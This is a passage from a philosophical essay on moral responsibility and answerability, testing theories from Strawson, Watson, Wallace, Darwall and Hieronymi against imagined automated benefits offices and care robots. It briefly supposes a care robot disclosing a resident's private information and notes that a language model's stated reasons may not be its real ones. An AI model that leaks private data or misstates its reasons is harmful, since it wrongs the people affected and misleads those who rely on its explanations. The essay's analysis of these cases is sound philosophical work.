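Some philosophers would reject premise 1 for a different reason. They think duties can fall on groups that are not agents. Holly Lawford-Smith collects several examples. Martha Nussbaum argues that humanity is obliged to provide everyone with certain capabilities. Peter Singer and Garrett Cullity place the main duty to relieve poverty on the affluent as a group. Bill Wringe thinks the duty to meet people's rights to subsistence falls on the world's whole population. A state or a company has procedures for making decisions, and many philosophers accept that it can have duties. Humanity and the affluent have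 no such procedures, and Lawford-Smith points out that they lack features of true collectives.

The usual objection to duties of this kind is that "ought" implies "can", only agents can do things, and humanity is not an agent, so there is nothing that humanity ought to do. Wringe (2010), in *Global obligations and the agency objection*, denies that considerations about agency rule out such duties. Wringe (2020), in *Global obligations, collective capacities, and 'ought implies can'*, replies that people can be able to do something together even when they do not form an agent. For example, four strangers might be able to lift a car off a cyclist, although none of them could do it alone.

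Wringe (2025), in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, adds an argument from regret. Sometimes no person or organised group can prevent a harm, but the people nearby could have formed a group able to prevent it. Wringe thinks it can be appropriate for those people to feel a kind of collective regret afterwards, and that this is evidence that they had a collective obligation.

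Stephanie Collins agrees that groups that are not agents can have abilities, but she thinks large ones such as "humanity" or "carbon emitters" cannot have obligations. These claims are compatible because "ought implies can" means only that having a duty requires ability. So even if Wringe is right about what humanity can do, this only removes an objection to global duties. The case for them must rest on something else, such as the rights of people who are starving.

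The dispute matters less for the offices than it may seem to. Humanity, the affluent and the four strangers all consist of people, each of whom can see a reason to help and act on it. Someone who finds Wringe convincing could therefore amend premise 1 to say that only something that can comply, or whose members can, has obligations. The amended premise would allow an office full of clerks to have duties, but it would still exclude a fully automated office A. Extending duties to something with no agents in it is a much bigger step.

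### Separating the rule from what is due

When a rule happens to be fair, we cannot tell from an office's decisions whether it is responding to the rule or to what the claimant is owed. To find out, we need cases where the rule requires something different from what the claimant is owed.

There will always be such cases if Frederick Schauer is right about rules. In *Three Concepts of Rules*, Moore (1991) reports Schauer's view that any rule will cover some cases it should not and miss some it should. A ban on dogs, for instance, also keeps out quiet dogs. But Moore points out that "should" here refers only to the goal of whoever made the rule. Suppose the managers chose a 28-day limit so that staff could check each claim before the former employer lost the records. Refusing the woman on day 40 might serve this goal perfectly and still be unfair to her. So a test of whether an office responds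 to what is due must show more than that the office serves its managers' goals.

We can start the test on office A with the fair rule, which gives hospital patients 90 days. Suppose someone mistypes the entry as 9. The office owes the patients the same as before, but it starts refusing almost all of them. Next, we restore the 90 and change the circumstances. A postal strike delays every form by five weeks, so people with an ordinary 28-day deadline miss it even if they posted their forms the day after they lost their jobs. Refusing them would be unfair, but the rule has not changed, so the office refuses them all. Its decisions change when the entry changes, but not when only the claimants' situation changes. Since we also know how office A works, we can be confident that further cases would go the same way.

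The result would mean less if a human clerk had made the same decisions. She might see that they were unfair but carry on because she was afraid of losing her job. Failing the test does not prove that someone cannot respond to moral reasons, unless we also know why they failed.

Office B does better in the postal strike. Hundreds of people complain, their letters trigger a review, and the review extends the deadline. To find out whether the office is responding to complaints or to fairness, we need a case in which the two would lead to different decisions. Suppose 500 people who forgot the deadline organise a letter-writing campaign, while six patients who are too ill to write send nothing. If the review procedure counts letters, the people who forgot will get more time and the patients will not. The managers could add a rule about campaigns and another about people who cannot write, but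 we could then look for cases those rules miss.

Human reviewers might think of the six patients without any rule telling them to. Somebody is then responding to what is due, but it may be the reviewers rather than the office. Which it is depends on how an organisation's decisions relate to those of its members.

People also rely on imperfect signs, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from the offices. A clerk cannot check directly whether a claimant was ill, so she relies on hospital certificates, and a good forgery will fool her. But once she hears about the forgeries, she stops trusting the certificates and looks for other evidence, because she was using them only to find out who had been ill. This suggests a harder test, in which we tell the office that one of its signs has become unreliable and see whether it looks for a better one. Office A cannot use this information, but Office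 B could if its procedure allows evidence about the rules to change them.

Suppose a system did well on all these tests, and its decisions matched what the claimants were due in many cases that nobody had planned for, even when the written rule required something else. This would show that it was not just applying the written rule, and premise 3 would be much harder to defend. It would not prove that the system was acting on moral reasons, because it might be relying on some cue that we had not yet thought to test separately from fairness, much as Kripke's sceptic can always find a function that fits every sum so far. Nor would it prove that the system had obligations, since under premise 1 the ability to comply is necessary for having them but may not be sufficient.

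Kant's shopkeeper could pass tests like these for years, because his prices are fair as long as fairness is good for business. We might discover his motive only when he served a tourist who would never return or tell anyone what she had paid. If he overcharged her, he would be failing in a duty he had all along, because he was always able to charge a fair price for the sake of fairness.

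## What exempts someone or something from moral demands

Kant's shopkeeper would deserve blame for overcharging the tourist, but a two-year-old who pocketed the tourist's change would not. Most people agree that the toddler is not to blame, but cannot say what makes the two cases different. Until that is clear, it is hard to know whether a benefits office is more like the shopkeeper or the toddler.

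Most later discussion starts from Strawson's (1962) account in *Freedom and Resentment*. He asked whether blame would make sense if determinism were true, meaning that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. He proposed to look first at how people actually react to one another.

### Strawson's account

If a man steps on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt. But she will resent the contempt in a way she would not resent the accident. People care a great deal about the attitudes that others' actions show. They demand some goodwill or regard from everyone they deal with, though they expect different things from a friend than from a stranger.

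According to Strawson, "the making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes" as resentment, indignation and guilt. He does not think that people first believe in the demand and then get angry when someone ignores it. In a community that demands honesty, people tend to resent it when others lie to them, feel indignant when others lie to a third party, and feel guilty when they lie themselves. Strawson thinks these reactions are connected in human beings. Someone who resented every slight to himself but never minded a slight to anyone else would be, he says, a kind of "moral solipsist".

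An excuse removes resentment by correcting a mistake about the act. If a woman resents a man for injuring her, and then learns that he didn't know he was hurting her or that he was pushed, she sees that he showed her no ill will. She stops resenting this injury, but she still expects goodwill from him and would resent a real slight later.

"He's only a child" works differently from an excuse, because the child may well have meant to hurt her. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), Pamela Hieronymi sums up an excuse as "the will was not ill" and what most philosophers call an exemption as "the ill will does not matter in the usual way". Strawson's examples of exemptions include young children, people with severe delusions, people who act compulsively and, temporarily, someone under great strain who "wasn't himself".

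People tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards those who are exempt, thinking about how to manage, treat or train them. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Someone who takes a wholly objective attitude towards another person can fight or negotiate with him, but cannot quarrel or reason with him.

People can also take this attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, to rest from "the strains of involvement", to help make policy, or out of curiosity. A manager might spend the morning treating her clerks as figures in a staffing plan, then argue angrily with one of them over lunch. So even if the claimant can treat the benefits office as a device that needs adjusting, this does not show that the office is exempt, because she could treat a clerk the same way.

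Children show that exemption comes in degrees. Parents scold a small child partly to train her and partly in earnest, and as she grows up the scolding gradually becomes fully earnest.

Strawson argues that people exempt a deluded man because he is "incapacitated in some or all respects for ordinary inter-personal relationships", not because earlier events fixed his behaviour. If determinism is true, earlier events fixed everyone's behaviour. If Strawson is right, we have to name a capacity that office A lacks in order to exempt it, and cannot exempt it just because its rules fix its outputs.

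### Four explanations of exemption

Strawson says little about what that capacity is. Russell (2011), in *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility*, considers this a major weakness, and several philosophers have tried to fix it.

Gary Watson suggested in 1987 that resentment is a form of address. A woman who resents an injury is addressing a demand to the person who injured her, and it makes little sense to address a demand to someone who cannot understand it. The demand need not reach the person, since people can resent the dead, but it must be one that the person could have understood.

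Watson saw a problem with this. Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978, seemed so contemptuous of morality that appealing to it was pointless. If this put him beyond moral address, the theory has what Robert H. Wallace calls a disturbing consequence, that "extreme evil exempts an agent from moral responsibility". A natural reply is that people are exempt if they cannot understand a moral demand, but not if they understand it and despise it. This distinction is sound but can be hard to apply. Harris had suffered terrible abuse as a child, which may have damaged his ability to understand as well as his willingness to listen.

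The philosopher R. Jay Wallace thinks it unfair to hold people to moral demands, and so expose them to blame, if they lack "reflective self-control". By this he means the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to govern one's behaviour by them. A clerk who loses her temper with a claimant is not exempt if she had both powers and failed to use them. Russell objects that having a general power does not give someone control over how they exercise it on a particular occasion.

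Michael Smith, in *Gary Watson*, proposes distinguishing an unused power from a missing one by comparing what happened with similar situations that might have happened. If the clerk has the power, she would have kept her temper in situations very like the real one, perhaps if she had stopped to imagine how the claimant felt. If she lacks it, she would have kept her temper only in situations much less like the real one.

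Stephen Darwall thinks that having moral obligations takes more than a grasp of moral reasons. Suppose a man is standing on a woman's foot. She could point out that she is in pain, which gives anyone who can relieve it a reason to do so. Or she could demand that he get off because it is her foot and he has no right to stand on it. Darwall thinks obligations depend on reasons of the second kind, which exist only because people have the authority to make claims on one another. To be under an obligation to her, the man must be able to recognise her authority and demand of himself that he move. Because this authority is mutual, he must also be able to make demands of others.

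Hieronymi (2024), in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism*, reads Strawson as relying on no special moral capacity. She takes "ordinary" to mean statistically ordinary. On this reading, people suspend their usual reactions to someone who lacks the capacities that most members of their actual community have, because tolerably ordinary relationships with that person do not work. She has come to think the label "exemption" is misleading and sometimes dangerous, and prefers to describe these as cases where others stop reacting to the quality of a person's will.

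### A child, a psychopath and office A

We can compare these accounts by applying them to a four-year-old who hits her brother, a psychopath who cheats his friends, and office A. Although real people diagnosed with psychopathy vary, philosophers usually discuss an idealised psychopath, who reasons well about getting what he wants but cannot see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them.

| What the exempt lack | Young child | Psychopath | Office A |
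|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of moral address | Exempt, but less so each year | Exempt from demands, though still cruel | Exempt |
| Reflective self-control | Exempt | Exempt if he cannot grasp moral reasons | Exempt |
| Competence to make and accept demands | Exempt | Exempt, although he makes demands | Exempt |
| Capacities ordinary in the community | Exempt among adults | Depends on how well he gets on with others | Exempt |

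The accounts all exempt the four-year-old, but they may differ on when she stops being exempt. She will probably understand "don't hit him, it hurts" before she can reliably stop herself, so she may meet Watson's condition before R. Jay Wallace's. She also says "that's mine!" long before she can hold herself to the same rule, and Darwall requires both. Hieronymi allows that an elementary school classroom can have its own standards, so a child who is exempt among adults may be an ordinary member of her class.

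Theorists disagree more sharply about psychopaths. According to *Responsibility status of the psychopath*, some think responsibility requires only a general ability to govern oneself by reasons, which psychopaths have. Others, including R. Jay Wallace, also require a grasp of specifically moral reasons, so his verdict depends on whether psychopaths understand those reasons. Psychopaths are often impulsive as well, but *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* notes that the main concern in philosophy and law has been whether they recognise moral reasons.

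Many psychopaths can state correctly which acts are wrong. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, argues that they should not be fully blamed even if they understand what morality requires. Someone might learn that hurting people is against the rules without appreciating what the harm means to the victim. On Levy's view, when such a person breaks the rule, he does something less serious than an ordinary person who acts the same way.

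In later work, Watson calls psychopaths cruel and not merely dangerous, so their acts are attributable to them, but he denies that others can hold them accountable, because they lack the capacity for mutual recognition. Darwall's account gives a similar result for a man who protests loudly when someone cheats him but sees other people's protests only as a nuisance. On Hieronymi's account, much depends on the people around him. If he is charming and holds down a job, his relationships may be ordinary enough for people to go on resenting him, and in a criminal gang he might seem little different from the other members.

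Office A is exempt on every account. It files the claimant's complaint without understanding it, and it has no ability to be fair that it failed to use. The clerk might have done better by paying more attention, but office A would have refused the claim in every similar situation unless somebody had changed its rule book. Its letters contain demands, such as for a form within 28 days, but the authority to make them belongs to the people who set up the office.

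### Machines that only mimic

Smith and Vickers extended Hieronymi's reading to machines in 2021. On their view, an AI is morally responsible only if members of the moral community are prone to respond to it with reactive attitudes and it really has the capacities that are ordinary among those members. These include the capacity to have such attitudes, to see them as demands and to respond to them. The standard does not rule out things other than individual human beings, and Deborah Tollefsen has argued that some groups meet it.

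They contrast "strong AI", which behaves like a person and has an inner life, with "weak AI", which mimics human behaviour but has no will. They conclude that weak AI is always exempt, however convincing it is and however much harm it does, because it can have neither good will nor ill will. They compare it to a coffee table that someone has banged a knee on. They would also accept a critic's view that a table was never a candidate for responsibility and so needs no exemption.

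The conclusion is less informative than it sounds, because it follows almost directly from the definition of weak AI. It is harder to find out which kind of system one is dealing with. Smith and Vickers reply that we cannot look inside other people either, and they borrow a rule from octopus research: credit the animal with a human-like capacity only when nothing else explains its behaviour. The rule is sensible for octopuses because they cannot have copied what people write about resentment. Developers train language models on such writing, so imitation will nearly always be another possible explanation, and even a machine that had the capacities might fail the test.

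Their requirement that people be prone to react also has an odd result. A machine with every relevant capacity would escape responsibility if people found it too strange to resent, however badly it treated them. If the same requirement applied to human beings, a community could exempt people by being prejudiced against them.

The accounts also disagree about what a machine would need to be morally responsible. R. Jay Wallace discusses Mr Spock, the unemotional character from *Star Trek*, who cannot feel resentment and so cannot hold anyone responsible. Russell points out that, under Wallace's theory, Spock could still have reflective self-control and so be responsible himself. Smith and Vickers would have to exempt him, since they count emotions among the ordinary capacities.

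### A reason or only a headcount

Smith and Vickers argue that weak AI would still be exempt even if it became so common that its capacities were the ordinary ones, just as three-year-olds would not become responsible for murder if they made up 55% of the world's population. This is surely right, but it is hard to explain by statistics, because a toddler's capacities would be the ordinary ones in a population made up mostly of toddlers. They can avoid this result by leaving toddlers out when they work out what is ordinary, but then they would be using something other than numbers to decide whom to count.

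Russell finds a similar problem in Strawson. Strawson argued that determinism could not show everyone to be exempt, because it would be contradictory for everyone to be abnormal. Russell replies that people are exempt because of incapacity, and everyone could be incapacitated without contradiction. For example, everyone could go blind, though blindness would then not be unusual.

Hieronymi accepts the statistical reading and defends it with another imagined society, in which everyone's memory and self-control are naturally no better than ours when we are fairly drunk. People there would expect less of one another rather than constantly exempt one another. Forgetting a request or blurting something out would not be rude among them, though we might find it rude.

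This is convincing for memory but much less so for moral capacities. Hieronymi concedes that a whole society could become unable to respect some group, until nobody reacted to treatment we would call contemptuous. She answers that people can still criticise such a society by appealing to ideals such as equality. Reformers can sometimes raise its standards too, because bigotry, unlike a naturally poor memory, is a limitation that social pressure can change.

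Ideals may show that a society demands too little, but they do not explain who is exempt. The last person in that society who still respects the despised group may find herself isolated. Hieronymi describes how others tire of such a reformer, stop engaging with her and come to see her as an irritating curiosity. Ordinary relationships with her no longer work, much as they don't with a man who has severe delusions. Yet she is not exempt from moral demands, since she understands them better than anyone around her. She differs from the deluded man in what she can understand and do.

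The headcount therefore helps explain how much a community can reasonably expect and when its members will stop reacting to someone. It does not explain why blaming a toddler is a mistake, but Watson's appeal to understanding and R. Jay Wallace's appeal to fairness both do.

### The people whom capacity tests exclude

Some critics object to using any list of capacities. *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025), a conference talk, argues that such lists describe adult humans whose minds work in the usual way, and so exclude many disabled people, children and animals from the start. The talk also discusses August Gorman, who finds "dehumanizing pity" in Strawson's treatment of mental illness, and Jules Holroyd, who objects to theories on which a community's own practices settle who is responsible. Victoria McGeer has compared being responsible to being fashionable, which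 depends entirely on the norms of fashion. Holroyd worries that a theory of this kind gives people no way to show that the practices are oppressive.

The talk argues that attitudes and policies forcibly exempt disabled people from their communities, and that this exemption is not natural. It favours relational accounts, which base community membership on relationships of dependence and care. Some Indigenous philosophers extend these relationships to animals and rivers. For example, a community may be responsible for looking after the habitat of salmon, and the salmon provide food in turn.

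Much of this criticism succeeds against exempting people because their minds differ from most people's, and against treating a diagnosis as proof of incapacity. Strawson's phrase "a hopeless schizophrenic" is a bad guide to who is exempt, because many people with schizophrenia understand moral demands and meet them. But a defender of capacity tests can agree. R. Jay Wallace asks whether a particular person could grasp a moral reason and act on it, and someone can do both without having a typical mind.

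Abandoning the question would also be unfair, since people could then blame a man for what he shouted at a nurse while delirious. Someone who is exempt still has rights, since a moral patient need not be a moral agent. A relational account would also have to explain why office A does not qualify, since many people depend on it and it depends heavily on them.

The critics are still right to worry about who applies the test. Whoever applies it often has power over the person being judged, and once others have decided that a woman is incapable, they may dismiss her objections as further evidence of her incapacity.

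### Burden and standing

Being non-exempt makes a person open to blame, so it may seem strange to want it. According to Strawson, people normally want others not to suffer, but when they feel indignation at an offender, they partly withdraw this goodwill and become readier to accept his punishment. Strawson regards this withdrawal as "the consequence of *continuing* to view him as a member" of the moral community. The offender may himself feel guilty and accept a punishment as just.

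The benefits are easiest to see when someone loses them. Suppose a clerk returns to work after a breakdown, and her colleagues decide that nothing she does is her fault. When she snaps at one of them, they let it pass, which spares her some reproaches. But when she complains that her manager has given her too many evening shifts, they let that pass too. Because they are managing her, she cannot have a real argument with them or properly apologise to them. As Strawson explains, to ask for forgiveness is partly to admit that others could properly resent what one did, and her colleagues have already decided that resenting her would be inappropriate.

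The objective attitude can also be harsher than blame. A just punishment has a limit that depends on how serious the wrong was, but treatment or supervision can continue for as long as others think a person needs it.

Office A loses nothing by being exempt, since it has no complaints of its own and no wish to be taken seriously. But the claimants may lose a good deal, because they are bound by the deadline in its letters and cannot hold the office to anything in return. The office's exemption does not extend to the people who set the deadline, so claimants who want someone to answer for it will have to turn to them.

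## What counts as answering a moral challenge

Suppose the claimant finds the manager who set the 28-day deadline and repeats her complaint to him. He understands that she wants him to justify the refusal or put it right. He tells her that he chose 28 days so that staff could check each claim before the former employer lost the records. He thinks about it and decides that this reason did not justify refusing someone who was in hospital. He admits that the refusal was unfair, pays her claim and changes the rule.

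His answer has five parts:

1. He takes her complaint as a demand, and not only as information.
2. He gives the reasons on which he acted.
3. He judges whether those reasons were good enough.
4. He takes a position, which could be to justify what he did, offer an excuse, admit the wrong or dispute the complaint.
5. He changes his conduct or makes amends.

Many good answers leave out something on the list. If the manager could justify the deadline, for instance, he would owe her no amends. But we can still look for the items on the list in offices A and B, which also respond to complaints.

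### Taking criticism as a demand

Angela Smith's account of responsibility explains why the manager cannot treat the complaint as merely unwelcome news. If someone calls a man ugly, he may feel hurt or amused, but he has nothing to defend. Someone who calls him selfish claims that he gives too little weight to other people's needs, and implicitly asks him to justify this or admit fault. In *Deep Responsibility*, Smith holds that a person is responsible for something if it would make sense to ask for her "justificatory reasons" for it.

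This demand makes sense only for things that reflect a person's judgment, which Smith thinks include much more than deliberate choices. Meyer (2016), in *Flavors of Responsibility*, recounts an example in which Smith forgets a close friend's birthday. She did not choose to forget, but her friend can still ask how she could, because what people remember partly reflects what they think is important. Similarly, the manager could not clear himself by saying that he had never thought about hospital patients, since that may be what the claimant objects to. Office A's rule book does not mention hospital patients either, but only the people who wrote it could have overlooked them.

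On Smith's view, then, a system is open to moral demands only if its outputs reflect its own assessment of reasons. Both offices can tell a complaint from a claim form, but the distinction only determines which procedure they run next. Office B does use the letter's contents, because complaints show where the deadline causes trouble. But a customer survey could show the same thing, and people who fill in surveys are not demanding anything. If office B would respond the same way to either, it is treating the woman's letter as information rather than as a demand.

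According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Coleen Macnamara thinks that to blame someone is to recognise the moral significance of what they did and call on them to recognise it too. She denies that blame is a demand. If she is right, the manager could answer fully by admitting that the refusal was unfair, without explaining why he chose 28 days. This is plausible for many complaints, since people often want acknowledgement more than reasons. But it would not make answering easier for the offices, because recognising that a refusal was unfair is at least as hard as reporting why it happened.

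### Having reasons to give

Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, follows the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe in distinguishing a "why?" that asks for someone's reasons from one that asks how the action came about. A person asked for her reasons can answer "no particular reason", just as she can answer "none" when asked how much money is in her pocket. If she says "I didn't know I was doing that", she rejects the question instead of answering it, as she would by saying "I have no pockets". Hieronymi suggests that anyone who asks for a person's reasons assumes she has settled for herself whether to do the thing.

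Beliefs and many feelings also embody answers to questions. Someone who believes that it will rain has answered the question of whether it will rain, and someone who resents a remark has taken a view on whether it was offensive. Others can ask either person for her reasons, and if she is rational, she will change her mind when she sees that they are bad. Hieronymi (2019), in *Agency and Responsibility*, contrasts these attitudes with headaches and colds, which people can explain but not justify.

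If the claimant asks office A why it refused her, the answer "because of the 28-day rule" explains how the refusal came about. Her question assumes that the office had its own reasons for thinking illness should make no difference, but it had none, because it never settled whether illness should matter.

Office B is a harder case because its review does seem to settle whether to change the deadline. An example from Hieronymi shows that not every reason can settle a question. A man cannot simply decide to believe something because believing it would please his wife, since her pleasure has no bearing on whether it is true. Suppose office B's procedure extends the deadline whenever 50 complaints arrive. The number of complaints may suggest that a rule is unfair, but the procedure settles only whether 50 arrived. Settling whether the deadline was fair would require weighing considerations such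 as whether the patients could have sent their forms sooner.

A system could pass Hieronymi's test without being a proper target of blame. She suspects that many creatures have their own reasons and are therefore answerable in principle, although it makes no sense to resent them. On her view, resentment makes no sense probably because they cannot take part in complex relationships, in which people recognise one another's expectations and form their own.

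Other philosophers think some attitudes belong to a person even though she has no justification to give. Meyer describes David Shoemaker's example of a serial killer's mother, who is convinced that her son has no redeeming features and that the world will be better off without him. Yet she is dejected on the day of his execution. Shoemaker says the feeling is truly hers but that it would be unreasonable to ask her to justify it. Meyer doubts that the request would be unreasonable, since "he is my son" may be reason enough. If Shoemaker is right, an office could have a character, such as harshness, without being answerable for it.

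### Explaining, justifying and owning

Office A might keep an audit trail, a record of the steps that led to each decision. The claimant's entry would show that her form arrived on day 40, that the limit was 28 days and that the office refused the claim. This explains the refusal, perhaps more accurately than most people can explain their own decisions, but does not justify it. The audit trail would be just as complete if the rules required the office to refuse everyone with red hair.

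According to *Answerability without Answers* (Hubbs 2013), to answer for something is to give reasons that at least purport to justify it. The managers could try to give such reasons by adding each rule's purpose to the audit trail, so that every refusal for lateness cites the need to check the employer's records. But if the claimant replies that her former employer still has all her records, this justification fails in her case, and office A will still cite it.

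Owning a decision means treating it as one's own to defend or withdraw. A lawyer can justify a client's decision without owning it. A clerk who refused a man's claim because she disliked his accent cannot justify the refusal, but she owns it when she admits that it was her doing and that it was wrong. If someone who owns a decision meets an objection she cannot answer, she must give up the decision or at least part of her defence of it, but no objection ever puts office A in that position.

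Audit trails are still useful because they let a claimant find a wrong date and a court check for discrimination. But Kiener (2023) distinguishes answerability from explaining oneself for the sake of good consequences. On the account he describes, a person should explain, justify or excuse her conduct because of its connection with her moral agency. A law could therefore require office A to produce an audit trail for every refusal without implying that the office is answerable for any of them.

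### Replying as part of a conversation

Michael McKenna's theory of responsibility suggests that better software for handling complaints would not help office A. In *Conversation and Responsibility*, McKenna argues that a responsible person's actions carry meaning, much as a speaker's remarks do, and that blame is like a reply.

In McKenna's main example, which Cogley (2013) describes in a review of McKenna's book, Leslie tells a racist joke in front of her friend Daphne. Daphne tells her the joke is reprehensible, storms off and later leaves her out of their usual lunch. Russell (2017), in *Michael McKenna, Conversation and Responsibility*, sets out McKenna's three stages. Leslie's joke is the "moral contribution" that opens the exchange. Daphne's reaction is "moral address". If Leslie then apologises or offers an excuse, she gives a "moral account" of herself.

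McKenna thinks that the abilities these stages require depend on one another. A competent moral agent has to understand how other people will take her acts, just as a competent speaker has to understand how they will take her words. Cogley illustrates this with Lennie, the immensely strong farm worker in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*. Lennie strokes a woman's hair and cannot understand why she screams, because he does not see that his strength is frightening. This lack of understanding would make it hard for him to answer her afterwards, but it had already affected how he acted, since he touched her without knowing what it would mean to her.

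Office A does not know what a refusal means to someone who has just come out of hospital. If McKenna is right, its refusal showed her neither regard nor disregard. Even if new software wrote her a moving reply, that would still be true of the refusal.

The comparison with conversation has its limits. Cogley points out that it is easy to say something intelligible in a conversation, since "What time is it?" fits almost anywhere, whereas resentment is appropriate only after a wrong. Russell objects that people can be justified in blaming someone even when expressing the blame would not help the dialogue. Much blame is also gossip, which the wrongdoer never hears. These objections apply mostly to McKenna's account of blame, and less to his claim that acting responsibly and understanding other people's reactions go together.

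### Disputing the demand

The manager could have answered the claimant without admitting anything. He might have argued that extra time for some people would delay everyone's payments, so a single deadline is fairer. He might also have questioned her right to complain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two common objections of this kind: that the matter is none of the critic's business, and that the critic has done the same thing without repenting. Neither would work against a woman complaining about her own claim, but both would count as answers because they address her demand and give a reason why it fails. Office A's standard letter gives no such reason and only quotes the deadline she is objecting to.

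People can also dispute a rule by breaking it. Maureen Sie argues in *Blameworthy Actions and Normative Disagreements* that others see this as disagreement only if they regard the rule-breaker as responsible. For example, if a foreigner refuses to use the polite form of address with his superiors, they will assume he has made a mistake until he convinces them that he knows the custom and rejects it.

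Sie's longer example is "Teen Mary", who is rude and dresses badly to protest against the importance people attach to politeness and proper dress. Most adults attribute this to her age, however good her arguments are. Her parents might make an exception to their rules for teenagers, but she wants them to reconsider the rules for everyone. They could take her seriously and still keep the rules, as long as they examined the rules and explained to her why they were keeping them.

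Exempting someone therefore protects a rule from that person's objections. Suppose a clerk pays a widower whose form arrived on day 40 because she thinks the deadline is cruel. If her manager decides she is overworked and sends her home for a week, he spares her a reprimand but stops listening to her. When office A pays a late claim, engineers likewise treat the payment as a malfunction and look for a mistyped entry in the rule book. They miss nothing by doing so, because office A has no view about the deadline.

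Sie warns that being a full member of a community and being regarded as one are uncomfortably alike, so anyone who wants to disregard someone's disagreement needs a specific reason. Office A's fixed rule book is a good reason to disregard its disagreement. It would be much harder to find a reason to disregard a system that broke its rule only where the rule was unfair, and then defended its decisions against objections nobody had prepared it for.

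The claimant may have meant that nobody should lose money for being late when they could not help it. If so, Office B's reform also looks less generous. Giving 90 days to people with a hospital certificate is like making an exception for teenagers. Office B can consider her objection only if its procedure allows it to question the deadline itself as well as add exceptions.

### A robot that says sorry

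Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, argues that some machines are already answerable in a limited way. He divides answerability into a subjective side, which concerns the reasons the actor had, and an objective side, which concerns the quality of the explanation. The explanation should be sincere and appeal to moral standards that others could accept. In his examples, a nurse who hurts a patient by accident and honestly says so does well on both sides. A patient who says she hurts people because it is fun gives her real reason, but not one that anyone else could accept.

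Kropf then imagines a robot that leads a group discussion in a nursing home and discloses private information about a resident called Tom. Tom is upset and demands an explanation, and the robot replies, "I'm sorry Tom." Kropf thinks the demand is justified, because the disclosure affects Tom's interests as much as if a person had made it. He also thinks the robot has something like reasons, since its programmed and learned decision structures guide it towards one action over another. It follows moral standards too, although people chose them for it. It falls short on sincerity because, although its output may reliably reflect its internal processes, it has no moral commitments of its own. Kropf concludes that care robots are answerable but not accountable, meaning that people can properly ask them for explanations but should not blame them.

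Shoemaker distinguishes being answerable for an action from being accountable for it. Meyer reports Shoemaker's example of a husband who every year gives his wife flowers she hates and never takes her hints. On Shoemaker's view, she can ask what he was thinking, but it would not be reasonable to hold him to account.

Kropf's argument from Tom's interests is less convincing, and another of his own examples shows why. A robot bumps into Ben, a nurse, who knocks into a patient, Eva, and she spills hot coffee on herself. Eva did not see the robot, so she can reasonably ask Ben to explain himself. Kropf infers that Ben is answerable even though he did not mean to bump into her. But Eva's question is reasonable partly because of what she does not know, and once Ben tells her about the robot, she may see that he had settled nothing. Similarly, Tom can reasonably question the robot, and the claimant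 can reasonably write to office A, before they know whether the robot or the office is the kind of thing that has reasons. Office A also affects people's interests and selects one output over another, so if that were enough, answerability would require very little.

The robot's apology also seems to fail Kropf's minimal standard of sincerity, unless something inside the robot corresponds to being sorry. A reply that reflected its processes might be "Nothing marked that information as private." Tom could use this to ask the staff to correct the settings, but it is really an audit trail written as a sentence. With a language model, there is also the problem that the reasons it states may not be its real ones.

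*Why care resists coding* (2026), an article on medical AI, warns that responsibility may become fragmented unless it stays clear which human beings have to answer, and that "procedural adequacy" may replace responsiveness as the standard of care. This would happen in the nursing home if the staff considered Tom's complaint closed once the robot had said sorry. Kropf resists passing all demands for an answer to the designers, because that would ignore what the robot contributed. But Tom can ask the robot what happened and also ask the staff to answer for it.

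### Whether suitable words are enough

A sceptic might reply that people only ever have each other's words to go on. The claimant cannot look into the manager's mind, and if a machine sent her the same letter, she would have the same evidence. Words also have moral effects. According to Helmreich (2013), apologising, forgiving and taking responsibility change the moral relations between people. An insincere promise is still binding, so perhaps an apology also works whether or not the apologiser means it.

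The comparison with promises counts against the sceptic. An actor who promises on stage to repay a debt owes nobody anything, even if he says the words perfectly. Promises bind people who can take on a commitment and then keep or break it. The manager's apology commits him in a similar way, because if he refuses another hospital patient next week for the same reason, she can hold him to what he admitted. The right words may be enough to answer a moral challenge, but only from a speaker who can take on such a commitment.

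A person can sometimes answer a moral criticism without words. Meyer points out that answerability seems to require the ability to put one's reasons into words, which is a high standard. But a man who has lost his speech after a stroke can accept a criticism by nodding and then repay what he owes.

An apology can use standard wording without being a mere form letter. After a postal strike, the manager might send 300 people the same letter apologising for refusing their claims, and mean it every time. "We apologise for any inconvenience" is different because it would go out whatever the complaint was. An apology has to identify the wrong in terms that the person who suffered it should be able to recognise. If the manager apologised to the claimant only for replying slowly, she could fairly tell him that he had missed the point. He would then have to correct or defend his apology, whereas office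 A would send the same letter again.

The person apologising also needs the authority to admit the wrong. A front-desk clerk can be sorry about the deadline, but she cannot admit on the office's behalf that it was unfair unless her role allows it. Cohen (2024) holds that corporations can apologise and sometimes ought to, which raises the question of who can apologise for them. Whether an apology also requires guilt is a separate question.

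Conduct often changes for reasons unconnected with the wrong, so changed conduct may not be better evidence of an answer than a letter. A clerk who is rude to claimants will stop being rude to them if her manager moves her to the archive. Office B might extend its deadline only because handling complaints had become expensive. Companies sometimes settle lawsuits by paying the victim while denying wrongdoing, and a victim who accepts the money may still feel that nobody has answered her.

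A change made for the right reason may still not be enough, since office B's new rule may leave the woman who prompted it unpaid. The managers could fix this by extending the procedure so that, whenever a review changed a rule, the office would reopen the old cases, pay what it owed and send each person a letter admitting that the earlier refusal was unfair.

Office B would then do nearly everything the manager did. But if its reviews still only counted letters, a letter-writing campaign by people who had forgotten the deadline would now win them an apology as well as more time, even though it had been fair to refuse them.

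## Expressing a self on reflection

If office B apologised to people who had merely forgotten the deadline, they would learn only that enough letters had arrived. They would learn more from the manager's apology, because it would show what he regards as unfair. Many philosophers think that responsibility for an act depends on this kind of connection between the act and whoever does it.

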